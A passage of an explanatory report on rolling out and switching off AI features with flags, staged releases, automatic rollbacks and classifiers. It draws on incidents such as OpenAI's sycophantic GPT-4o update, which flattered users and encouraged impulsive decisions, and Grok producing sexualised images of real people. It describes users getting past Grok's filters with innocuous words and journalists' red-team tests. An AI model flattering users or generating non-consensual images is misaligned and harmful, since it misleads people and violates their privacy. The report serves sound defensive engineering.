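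Netflix, Optimizely and Amplitude have used related tests, according to Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) applies sequential testing to software releases, because deploying more often risks an occasional defective release. How soon such a test raises an alarm depends partly on traffic, and the shop's canary group gets only one new answer every 86 seconds.

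Spotify checks at intervals rather than continuously. It uses a group sequential test, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm among the checks. That would suit a shop whose staff review the canary's answers once a day.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three separate changes. All three were in the product around the model, and they did not affect Anthropic's API, which other companies use to access its models directly.

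| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic made the first change because the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the screen seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter, which Anthropic considered a good tradeoff. When users disagreed, it made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. After more complaints, it reversed the change.

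The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break. The program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn. Claude kept working while losing track of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

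The third change told the model to write at most 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the change internally for weeks and found no problem. During the investigation, it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew that instruction.

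Anthropic's internal tests found a loss of quality from the first of the three problems, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The tests missed the second because they never reproduced the right kind of session, and the third because they covered too few tasks. Many staff were also using builds that differed from the public one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three, which is a little unfair on the first.

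Diagnosis was harder because the first two changes were live together for 12 days and each affected different users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation. Outside evidence was more specific. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. InfoQ also relays a Reddit user's report that the instruction to be brief was still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed it. One user's report is weak evidence, but it is a reason to check what the model actually receives after a rollback.

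Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public build, to run broad evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines in the prompt. It also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" (waits under observation before a wider release) for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the team's code reviews combined several layers of automated checks with AI reviewers and required human approval depending on risk.

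Gradual rollouts would probably have helped most with working out which change caused which problem. If 5% of users had received the shorter replies while the rest kept the old instructions, Anthropic could have compared the two groups instead of sorting through complaints about everything at once. A 3% drop is about the size that Uber's system needs 18,000 users to rule out. A popular product has that many users, but somebody still has to choose a measure that reflects good programming. The bug in idle sessions would have been easier to miss. A canary lasting an hour would have contained almost no sessions that had been idle for an hour, and in a longer one the affected sessions could have been too few to change the average noticeably.

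### What a staged release cannot show

A small release can miss faults that only rare inputs trigger. If the assistant gives dangerous advice about one discontinued heater, and a customer asks about it once in 100,000 messages, the shop needs about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the question. That takes 300 days at 1% exposure or three days at full release, so the fault will almost certainly appear after the rollout has finished. Deliberately testing questions about recalled products is a better remedy than waiting longer. Even careful operators can miss such faults in software. The code behind Google Cloud's outage in June 2025 had passed a region-by-region rollout in which nothing triggered the faulty part.

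Other harms take longer to appear. A false summary in a customer's record does nothing until an employee relies on it, perhaps two months later. Amazon's teams watch for what Liguori calls "slow burning" effects after each step, but only for hours or days. Early approval can also mislead, as when OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 pleased users in small trials. The shop could have staff compare a sample of summaries with the original conversations instead of waiting for errors to cause harm.

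A small release also can't reproduce effects that depend on large numbers of users. Google notes that performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a canary run in a quiet hour may miss them. In the shop, suppose the new model tells 4% of customers to phone the warehouse. At 1% exposure, the warehouse gets 40 extra calls a day and copes. At full release it gets 4,000, and customers with urgent problems can't get through. Reviewers reading the answers miss the problem because each one looks reasonable. To catch it, the team would have to multiply the canary's 40 calls by 100 and check whether the warehouse could handle that many.

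Finally, the shop cannot stage changes that the provider makes. If the provider changes the system behind a model that both groups use and makes its answers worse, both groups are affected together and the comparison shows no difference. In 2025 a bug at Anthropic degraded some answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 between 26 August and 5 September, according to a notice that Willison (2025) quotes. A shop that had finished a careful rollout of either model in July would still have been exposed.

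The shop needs a fixed standard as well as a comparison group to guard against this. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that deployers write down the behaviour they depend on, build tests for each category of risk, and check updates against them. Its exploratory trial used responses generated by hand through Claude's web interface, where versions could be identified only by the visible model name and the time. The trial gives little idea of how many silent changes such tests would catch.

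The shop can also keep scoring live answers after the rollout ends. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, the problem of detecting a shift in a stream of measurements. The shop can use the score from the sequential test for this if it resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Without the reset, months of good answers would push the score so low that a new fault might take weeks to raise it. Because this monitoring never ends, it will eventually produce a false alarm at any threshold. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets a real fault run longer before anyone investigates.

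## How long it takes to stop a faulty feature

A faulty feature keeps doing harm until four things have happened. A person or monitoring program notices the fault (detection), and someone chooses a response (decision). The changed flag then reaches every running copy of the software (propagation), and the software finishes the requests it had already accepted.

Suppose the shop has released the faulty model to all its customers. The assistant writes about 69 new answers a minute, and 1 in 500 is harmful.

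| Part of the delay | Minutes | Answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 | 2,083 | 4.2 |
| Decision | 15 | 1,042 | 2.1 |
| Propagation | 1 | 69 | 0.14 |
| Finishing accepted requests | 10 | 694 | 1.4 |
| Total | 56 | about 3,900 | about 8 |

Flag services compete on propagation time (the third row), where the shop has the least to gain. Cutting it from 60 seconds to one would prevent about 0.14 harmful answers. Written instructions that let the engineer on call decide in five minutes instead of 15 would prevent ten times as many.

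Thirty minutes is also optimistic for detection. If customers report only 1 harmful answer in 20, there is about a one-in-five chance that anyone has complained by then. The first complaint comes after 2.4 hours on average, when the assistant has given 20 harmful answers. The example therefore assumes that the shop checks answers as they go out. Even after a prompt complaint, finding the cause may take much longer, as when Anthropic needed more than a week to trace one of its Claude Code faults.

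The last row assumes a backlog of accepted messages, which the assistant works through at its full rate. If the work tapers off steadily instead, the assistant produces about 350 answers in the ten minutes. The app can avoid most of these answers by checking the flag again just before it calls the model, so that queued messages get the fallback. An agent's task may run for hours, and stopping it halfway can cause new problems.

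### How a flag change reaches the software

The fastest method is an open connection, which lets the flag service send each change as soon as somebody makes it. LaunchDarkly's *Built for speed and reliability* gives a time of 200 milliseconds, but this is the vendor's own figure and can apply only to connected copies of the application. A copy that has lost its connection could keep running a faulty assistant until it reconnects.

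With polling, each copy checks for changes at regular intervals. ConfigCat's *Polling Modes & Caching* lists a default interval of 60 seconds. The default is 45 seconds in the program AWS supplies to fetch AppConfig settings on container services. Kameleoon, which sells software for experiments and feature flags, polls every 60 minutes unless the customer changes the setting.

Phone apps refresh least often. Many get their flags from Remote Config, a service in Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers. An app can request new settings at any time, but by default it gets the stored ones again if it last fetched them less than 12 hours ago.

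The table compares these defaults as if all the shop's new answers depended on each one. Copies poll at different times, so they wait half the polling interval on average.

| Method | Default interval | Average wait | Extra harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open connection (LaunchDarkly) | None | 0.2 seconds | Less than 0.001 |
| Polling (AWS) | 45 seconds | 22.5 seconds | 0.05 |
| Polling (ConfigCat) | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 0.07 |
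| Polling (Kameleoon) | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 |
| Phone app (Firebase) | 12 hours | 6 hours | 50 |

Unleash argues that streaming flags over an open connection is less impressive in practice than in a demonstration, and the arithmetic for the shop's own servers supports this.

The time a shutoff takes to reach every copy of an assistant matters a great deal when harm accumulates quickly. Suppose attackers find a phrase that makes the assistant refund any order, and a script uses it 200 times a minute. If the shutoff takes a minute to reach every copy, the attackers collect 200 more refunds, compared with about three if it takes one second.

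Copies that rarely refresh also add harmful answers. Suppose a fifth of the shop's answers, or 20,000 a day, start in a phone app that reads the flag itself and refreshes every 12 hours. The average wait of six hours adds about 5,000 answers, ten of them harmful. That is more than all four parts of the delay combined produced in the first example.

### Phone apps that wait for the next session

Six hours may even be too low an estimate. In an August 2026 post on reducing fetches, Firebase (2026) advises developers to have the app open with the settings stored during the previous session, then fetch new ones in the background for the next session. It suggests waiting at least 12 or 24 hours between fetches.

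Suppose a customer opens the shop's app once a day, at 9 a.m., and the shop turns the assistant off at 10 a.m. on Monday. On Tuesday the app applies the old settings and then fetches the new ones, which it applies on Wednesday. The change takes effect for this customer 47 hours after the shop made it, even though a fetch usually takes less than a second, according to Firebase's *Remote Config troubleshooting and FAQ*.

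The advice appeared just before Firebase began charging for heavy use on 1 September 2026. Projects now pay $0.06 per 10,000 fetches beyond the first 100,000 each day. For an app with 200,000 users who each open it ten times a day, fetching at every launch would cost about $11 a day, while fetching once a day per user would cost about 60 cents. Firebase also wants apps to open quickly and use less battery, but the fetch charges alone are a poor reason to delay an emergency switch by half a day.

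Firebase also offers an open connection and recommends it for parts of an app that need instant updates, such as flags. According to Firebase's *Understand real-time Remote Config*, the app tells the server which version of the settings it has. If a newer version exists, or as soon as somebody publishes one, the server signals the app, which fetches the new settings regardless of the minimum interval. The app's code must then activate them.

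The connection works only while the app is on the screen. LaunchDarkly's software for Android also drops its stream when the app goes into the background and polls infrequently instead, according to LaunchDarkly's *Class StreamingDataSourceBuilder*. This is seldom a problem for a chat assistant, because customers have the app on the screen while they chat. The shop could open the connection whenever a customer opens the chat screen. An app that writes summaries in the background would need another way to receive updates.

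The better remedy is to check the flag on the shop's server as well. If every message to the model passes through the server, the server can send the fallback within a minute, even if the phone's settings are out of date. The customer may still see a chat window that should have disappeared. This check doesn't work if the app calls the model provider directly.

Web pages can have the same problem on a smaller scale. A tab that a customer leaves open all day could keep the flag values it loaded in the morning unless the page polls for new ones or refreshes them some other way. Eppo, another flag service, offers polling as an option for browser apps, and its sample code sets the interval to 30 seconds.

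### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

The four parts take different shares of the total time when a fault is obvious right away. Google Cloud's June 2025 outage did not involve an AI feature, but Google published unusually exact times for it. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), an affected customer's status page, reproduces Google's report in full.

The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google had added a new kind of quota check two weeks earlier. The new code came with a "red button", an emergency switch to disable it, but no feature flag to turn it on gradually. It also did not handle errors properly.

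| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 May | Google adds the code and releases it region by region; nothing triggers the faulty part |
| 12 June, about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time | A policy change with blank fields spreads worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashes repeatedly in every region |
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers are working on the incident |
| Within 10 minutes | They know the cause and start preparing the red button |
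| About 25 minutes | The red button is ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | The rollout is complete, and smaller regions begin to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public notice; the outage had disabled its status page |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The large us-central1 region recovers fully |

The faulty policy reached every region in seconds. Google detected the problem in two minutes because every region was crashing, but after finding the cause, it took about half an hour to get a switch working everywhere. About half of that time went to preparation, which a team can do before an incident.

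Recovery took longest in the large regions, where restarting copies of Service Control all read from the same database at once and overloaded it. Google had not used randomised exponential backoff, a standard precaution that makes each copy wait for random, lengthening intervals before retrying. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, calls this a classic example of saturation. The shop could cause a smaller overload if its switch worked only after a restart, as in Romitelli's program, and an engineer restarted every copy at once.

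The outage lasted longer for customers than Google's 40 minutes suggests. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records that the software-hosting company's service was disrupted for 2 hours and 56 minutes, until about three hours after the faulty policy went out.

Google says a feature flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, its testing environment. This is probably right only if somebody had tested a policy with blank fields there. Otherwise the benefit of a flag would have depended on how far the rollout had got by 12 June. If Google had turned the check on only for internal projects, the damage would have been small. If it had finished the rollout, the flag would have given it a second way to turn the check off, besides the red button.

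Google also promised to roll out such data in steps, even where the business wants it everywhere at once. Hochstein wonders what new faults will appear when regions temporarily hold different data. For a shop, it makes more sense to turn features on slowly and off all at once, provided the team has tested the fallback under full load. If the shop turned its assistant off on the gradual schedule that AWS recommends for flags, with 20% of targets every six minutes, the last group would get the change after 24 minutes. In that time the assistant would write about 830 more answers, one or two of them harmful.

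### OpenAI's flattering model, April 2025

Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, the company had reason to suspect the update was faulty. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new model did well on standard tests before launch and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that it "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

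The trial was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judged it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating it had used to help train the update. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such ratings, whether or not its answers are good for people. OpenAI's earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

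The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched the results for two days and by Sunday was sure something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it could do quickly, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI attributes that time to keeping the service stable and avoiding new faults.

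The new version was fully live for about two days before the first correction, a prompt change, and for three to four days before the old version was back everywhere. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If each had used it only once a week, that would still have been about 71 million people on an average day, though not all would have used GPT-4o. A day is a long time for a rollback at that scale, so the prompt change was clearly worth making first. OpenAI has not published figures on how much of the flattery the prompt change removed.

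The shop could respond in the same order. If it rents its model and the provider already has the old version running, a flag can switch to it in a minute. If the provider must bring the old version back into service, or the shop runs its own model and has moved its servers to the new version, the shop should expect the switch to take hours and have an interim measure ready.

OpenAI has since said that it will let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when trials look good. It also planned an early test phase for users who want to give feedback. In this case, listening to the testers would have avoided the incident. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how many good releases the new rule will delay.

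### Meta's image feature, July 2026

Some features do harm while working as designed, and detecting that harm depends on public reaction. On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator inside its Meta AI chatbot. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person's likeness into a picture. Account holders had to opt out to prevent this, and Meta did not notify them when somebody used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

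Complaints came quickly. OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public incident monitor, is dated 8 July. The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) reports that on 9 July SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, urged its members and other Instagram users to opt out.

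Meta withdrew the tagging feature on 10 July, three days after launch, writing that it had heard the feedback and that the feature had "missed the mark" (Meta, 2026). The announcement still described Muse Image's other functions, so Meta withdrew only the tagging feature, not the whole model.

Three days is quick for a large company to reverse a public launch, but complaints can't be relied on to work as well elsewhere. Meta's critics, who included a union and a well-known actor, objected to the published design, so they did not have to find a harmful picture first. The people in the pictures were not notified, so they could not easily have reported a particular one. The shop's customers are in a similar position if the assistant writes a false summary in a record they never see.

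Technical alarms would not have helped Meta either, because generating a picture of an unwilling person takes no longer than generating any other picture. Reviewing the opt-out rule before launch might have helped, because SAG-AFTRA objected to the rule itself.

### Letting a program pull the switch

An automatic trigger eliminates the time spent waiting for someone to decide to act, and it may also shorten detection. In February, AWS (2026) announced a link between its AppConfig flags and New Relic, a monitoring service. If errors or response times rise while a flag change is going out, the system restores the earlier setting without waiting for an engineer. AWS says this reduces the time between detection and repair from minutes to seconds.

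About every ten seconds, LaunchDarkly's version, called a guarded rollout, compares users who have the change with users who don't. It uses sequential testing, which allows such frequent checks, but the shop's canary group gets so little traffic that most checks would have no new data. LaunchDarkly's *Regression detection* also requires a minimum sample before the system can reach a result.

Suppose the shop had a program that could identify every harmful answer. At full release, the simple sequential test described earlier would take about two hours to detect that the rate had doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, by which time the feature would have given 17 harmful answers. If 1 answer in 50 were harmful, the test could raise the alarm in less than four minutes, after five harmful answers. A further minute of propagation would then add 1.4, so propagation accounts for a larger share of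 the harmful answers when detection is faster.

In practice, automatic triggers mostly monitor signals that are easier to measure than the quality of an answer. AWS's *Monitoring deployments for automatic rollback* suggests much the same technical alarms that Amazon's own teams use, and a chatbot that invented a returns policy would not set them off. For AI features, LaunchDarkly's *Product Updates* lists user feedback alongside the amount of text going in and out, response times, and failed or successful completions. Feedback is the most promising of these, but users gave good ratings to the flattering version of GPT-4o, which was a bad model, so a trigger based on those ratings might have registered it as an improvement.

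Automatic rollback is also unavailable once a rollout is complete. AWS monitors a deployment for a set period after the last step (*finalBakeTimeInMinutes*), then considers it no longer eligible for automatic rollback. This kind of trigger also can't undo a provider's unannounced change to the model.

These systems can roll back a release for reasons other than harm. LaunchDarkly undoes a release that has reached too few users by the end, even if the team has turned off automatic rollback. AWS AppConfig reverses a deployment if an alarm has insufficient data. This is sensible for a launch but could be dangerous in an emergency. Suppose the shop turns the assistant off through an ordinary deployment, and one alarm measures the assistant's answers. When the answers stop, the alarm runs out of data, and AppConfig may turn the assistant back on. AWS offers a way to revert a completed deployment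 regardless of alarms, and warns that alarms can block a new change during an emergency. The shop would need to know which route its own switch uses.

An automatic rollback may also be incomplete. LaunchDarkly lets one flag depend on another, but rolling back a flag does not undo changes to the flags that depend on it. If the shop released a new model and then changed a dependent flag for the refund tool, an engineer would have to reverse the refund change separately.

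### False alarms against harm avoided

If an engineer would take 15 minutes after an alarm to decide to turn the assistant off, a program that turns it off immediately on the same alarm prevents about 1,040 answers per real fault, two of them harmful.

Suppose the shop has two real faults a year and one false alarm a month. After each false alarm, the engineer needs 30 minutes to confirm that nothing is wrong and turn the assistant back on.

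```
harmful answers avoided = 2 faults × 15 minutes × 69.4 / 500      ≈ 4 a year
needless fallbacks      = 12 false alarms × 30 minutes × 69.4     ≈ 25,000 a year
```

About 6,000 requests get the fallback needlessly for each harmful answer avoided. That is too many if the harm is a wrong returns period, which the shop can correct by honouring what the assistant said, but it may be acceptable if the assistant is telling people to use a heater that catches fire. For a fault that makes 1 answer in 50 harmful, the number of needless fallbacks drops to about 600 per harmful answer avoided.

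At night, turning the assistant off automatically prevents more harmful answers but also causes more needless fallbacks. If nobody would see an alarm for eight hours, automation prevents about 67 harmful answers per fault at the average rate of traffic, but each false alarm sends 33,000 requests to the fallback. With the same numbers of faults and false alarms, there would still be about 3,000 needless fallbacks for each harmful answer avoided. Paying an engineer to be on call would let the shop stop faults and correct false alarms sooner.

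A milder automatic response changes the result much more. If the program switches to the earlier model instead of turning the assistant off, customers lose only the new model's improvements during a false alarm. The shop could then accept a false alarm every week. An engineer would still have to deal with faults that affect both models, such as an error in the shop's documents.

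## Finding the places a switch does not reach

A flag stops only the code that checks it. The calculations so far assume that every answer the assistant writes depends on the flag, but after a year the shop may use the same model, prompt or documents in several other places. The people who added those uses may not know that the flag exists.

### Where the gaps come from

The table lists common kinds of gap, how each could arise in the shop, and a test to run while the assistant is off.

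| Gap | How it arises | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Second product | A tool that answers customers' emails uses the same faulty model but has a separate flag, or none | Send the tool an email |
| Developer interface | Partner shops send questions straight to the server, and only the website's code checks the flag | Send a question with a partner's credentials |
| Old app version | The shop added the check in version 5, and some phones still run version 4 | Ask a question from the oldest version that still works |
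| Scheduled job | A nightly program writes messages about late parcels without going through the chat code | Run the job by hand |
| Copied prompt | The marketing team pasted the assistant's instructions, including an error, into its own tool | Search code and logged prompts for a distinctive sentence |
| Model on the user's device | The phone writes the text itself, so no request reaches the shop's server | Try the feature on a phone that is offline and on one with old software |
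| Downloaded weights | Somebody has a copy of the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, and runs it elsewhere | None that finds every copy |

Version 4 of the app doesn't check the flag, so changing the flag will never affect it, whereas a phone that is slow to refresh will eventually pick up the change. The shop's server has to reject requests from version 4.

The switch can fail to stop the nightly job even if the job's code checks the flag. Suppose an engineer turns the assistant off for customers in one country. The job handles messages in bulk and reads the flag without specifying a customer, so the country rule doesn't match and the job gets the value for everyone else, which is still "on".

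Copied prompts are hard to find because people edit what they copy. The shop could put a meaningless reference code in the assistant's instructions and search for it in everything the company sends to a model. The search will find lightly edited copies but miss any prompt that a colleague has rewritten from scratch.

Checking a flag only at a feature's entry points is safe if somebody knows them all. The second check, made just before the model call to catch queued messages, also covers entry points that nobody listed. The shop could put this check in a gateway, a program that all its model calls pass through. If only the gateway holds the provider's credentials, other code can't bypass it. But every AI feature stops when the gateway breaks.

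### Grok's image tools, January 2026

On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI, the company behind Grok, introduced a button that let users edit any picture on X, including other people's. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes three ways to use Grok. People could chat with it inside X, use xAI's standalone app and website, or tag the @Grok account in a thread, where anyone could see the resulting picture. X and xAI began investigating on 28 December, after users had made sexualised pictures of real people, including children.

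xAI restricted the @Grok account first. It told the commissioner that on 8 January it stopped the account from making sexualised pictures of identifiable people and limited image generation there to paying subscribers. The standalone app still made pictures for people without a subscription the next day, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Image editing also remained available on X's desktop site and through a long press on a picture in X's phone app, as TechSpot reported. xAI says it extended the block on sexualised pictures to the chat inside X and to the standalone app and website on 14 January. By its own dates, then, two of the three routes stayed open for six more days.

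The first restriction changed what the @Grok account produced. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found that about half of the account's pictures in a late-December sample showed people in minimal clothing. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. Anyone monitoring only that account would have thought the problem was nearly over.

X's public announcement on 14 January was narrower than what xAI later told the commissioner. According to DW, X said it had stopped all users from having the Grok account edit real people into revealing clothing. But it blocked users from generating such pictures only where they are illegal, and its statement did not mention the standalone site, according to Matthews (2026) in the Washington Times. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics found that he could still upload a photo to that site and have the person put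 in a bikini.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a more systematic test. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another, and told it that the people in them had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a longer version of the same story, reports that Grok made sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) on 14–16 January and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts every time. The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement, because with so few prompts a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

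On 9 March, 60 days after the first restriction, Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that combats online sexual abuse, used Grok to turn a photo of a real person into a sexualised video, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026). In a letter dated 6 March, the companies' lawyers had "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted such images on X or on grok.com. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that xAI argued in court that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. On 26 March the Amsterdam court prohibited such images of people living in the Netherlands, with fines of €100,000 a day for each company. The companies had failed to show that their measures worked, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's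 summary of the ruling.

Two faults could explain these results. Before 14 January, users could avoid the block by choosing another route. After that date, if xAI's account is correct, every route had the block, but it missed many forbidden requests. A single forbidden picture doesn't show which fault produced it. Fixing the first fault requires a complete list of routes, and fixing the second requires a better way of recognising forbidden requests.

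The companies' own figures are inconclusive. X said in March that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok". The Privacy Commissioner of Canada objected that X had not given the original total, and xAI had no reliable way to count such pictures on the standalone service. The commissioner asked the companies to suspend the image tool on all their products until they could show that the safeguards were sufficient. They refused, but agreed to yearly outside audits of all three routes. The audit recommendation does not name the API that xAI sells to developers, which could be a fourth route.

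xAI had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general before the scandal, but not those of the @Grok account. It argued that the account was merely "an alternative means of access" to services that already existed. This is an easy mistake to make with any new route, because the model and the data are the same. But pictures from this route were public by default, and most of the reported abuse happened there.

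The British regulator Ofcom's investigation into X was still open in October (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026), and two US state attorneys general sued Musk's companies in November (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026).

### Blocking a feature, a topic or a behaviour

Also in January 2026, Google removed some of its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. The Guardian had found that summaries about liver tests gave normal ranges without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so people with abnormal results might think they were healthy. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that Google removed the summaries only for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole.

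One of those phrases was "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The Independent reported that searches for "lft reference range", which uses the abbreviation for liver function test, still produced an AI Overview, and that Google said it was reviewing the new examples. Several hours after the Guardian's report, none of the reworded searches the newspaper had tried produced one, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. But Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its conversational search. Nobody outside the company knows how many other wordings still produced an AI Overview.

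Google was trying to block a topic, which is harder than blocking a feature. A program can block a feature by checking which function it is about to run, and that information is always available. Blocking a topic requires classifying what each request is about. Blocking a behaviour, such as undressing people in photos without their consent, also requires assessing what the answer does, which can depend on facts missing from the request. For example, Grok could not determine from a photo whether the person in it had consented.

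A program that decides what to block is a classifier, and it will miss some things it should block and block some things it should allow. A list of exact phrases is a very simple classifier that rarely blocks the wrong request but misses almost every rewording.

Suppose the shop recalls a heater and wants the assistant to stop discussing heaters, which come up in 1,000 of the assistant's 100,000 daily requests. The classifier recognises 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests.

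```
heater questions missed    =  1,000 × 5%  =  50 a day
other questions blocked    = 99,000 × 1%  = 990 a day
```

More than half of the blocked requests have nothing to do with heaters. The shop can make the classifier stricter, which lets fewer heater questions through but blocks more unrelated requests. If it turns off the whole assistant instead, no heater question gets through, but the other 99,000 requests get the fallback too.

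These error rates apply to customers who ask ordinary questions. Somebody who wants a forbidden answer can keep rewording the request. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. According to X and xAI, some of Grok's users got past its safeguards by using innocent words such as "paint" and "floss".

A classifier can also work well for one group and badly for another. After Grok seemed to have become more reluctant to undress women, a reporter for The Verge tried photos of himself. Grok removed his clothes in the app, in the chat on X, and on the website without an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Sometimes nobody has measured the error rate that matters most. xAI and X admitted to the Dutch court that they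 had not tried prompts that gave a child's age, because making sexual images of children is illegal. The law is a real obstacle to testing, but without those tests the companies had little basis for saying that Grok could not make such images.

If the harm is serious and nobody knows the classifier's error rate, turning the feature off is the safer choice. Meta could withdraw its Instagram tagging tool cleanly in July 2026 because the tool was a single feature. Google could not stop AI Overviews on health alone as cleanly, because even a broad ban would have needed a classifier to decide whether "lft" was a medical term.

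### Models on phones and downloaded weights

In December 2024, Apple's software summarized a BBC news alert on an iPhone and falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name. Willison (2024) understood that a small Apple model generated such summaries on the phone itself.

The BBC complained to Apple by 14 December. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update that would make clearer when AI had written a summary. After more criticism, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3 on 16 January 2025, at least 33 days after the complaint. The finished version reached the public on 27 January, at least 44 days after the complaint.

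Apple spent most of that time deciding what to do. Even after it decided, the change reached people only through a software update. Silicon Republic reported that summaries had been available since iOS 18.1, and Apple's statement tied the suspension to the new versions. A phone still running 18.1 or 18.2 therefore presumably kept summarising the news until its owner installed the update or turned summaries off.

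A model on a phone can still have a remote switch if the developer includes one before release. One design requires regular permission to keep running:

```
if latest setting is "on" and it arrived less than 24 hours ago:
    summarise the notification on the phone
else:
    show the original notification
```

A phone that loses its connection stops using the feature within a day, whereas with an ordinary stored flag it could continue for months. But people who are offline for longer than a day lose a feature that might be working properly, and an outage at the developer lasting more than a day turns the feature off for everybody. This seems a good tradeoff for news alerts, because the original headline is an adequate fallback.

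This check works only while the developer controls the program around the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run them in a program without the check. The developer can take the file off its website and forbid further use in its licence, but neither stops a copy already running. The developer therefore has to find serious faults before publishing the weights.

The shop is in a better position if it downloads somebody else's model and runs it on its own servers, because it can turn those servers off. But it still has to know which machines hold a copy. A team may have put one on a spare machine for an experiment, and that copy won't show up in traffic to a provider or on a provider's bill.

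### Counting the calls that continue

The tests in the first table find only the gaps somebody has thought of. To find the rest, the shop can turn the assistant off and count the model calls that continue.

1. **List every caller.** The provider's bill or usage records can show which credentials made calls, and network logs show which of the shop's machines connected to the provider. The shop needs both. Three teams that share one credential look like a single caller on the bill, while an app that calls the provider directly from customers' phones doesn't appear in the shop's network logs. Another team may have its own account, or buy the same model through a cloud company that sends a separate bill.
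2. **Turn the assistant off.** The shop should try this first on a private test copy of its site, but the copy has no old phones or partner shops sending it messages. The real measurement has to take place on the live site, preferably at a quiet time and with staff ready to help customers.
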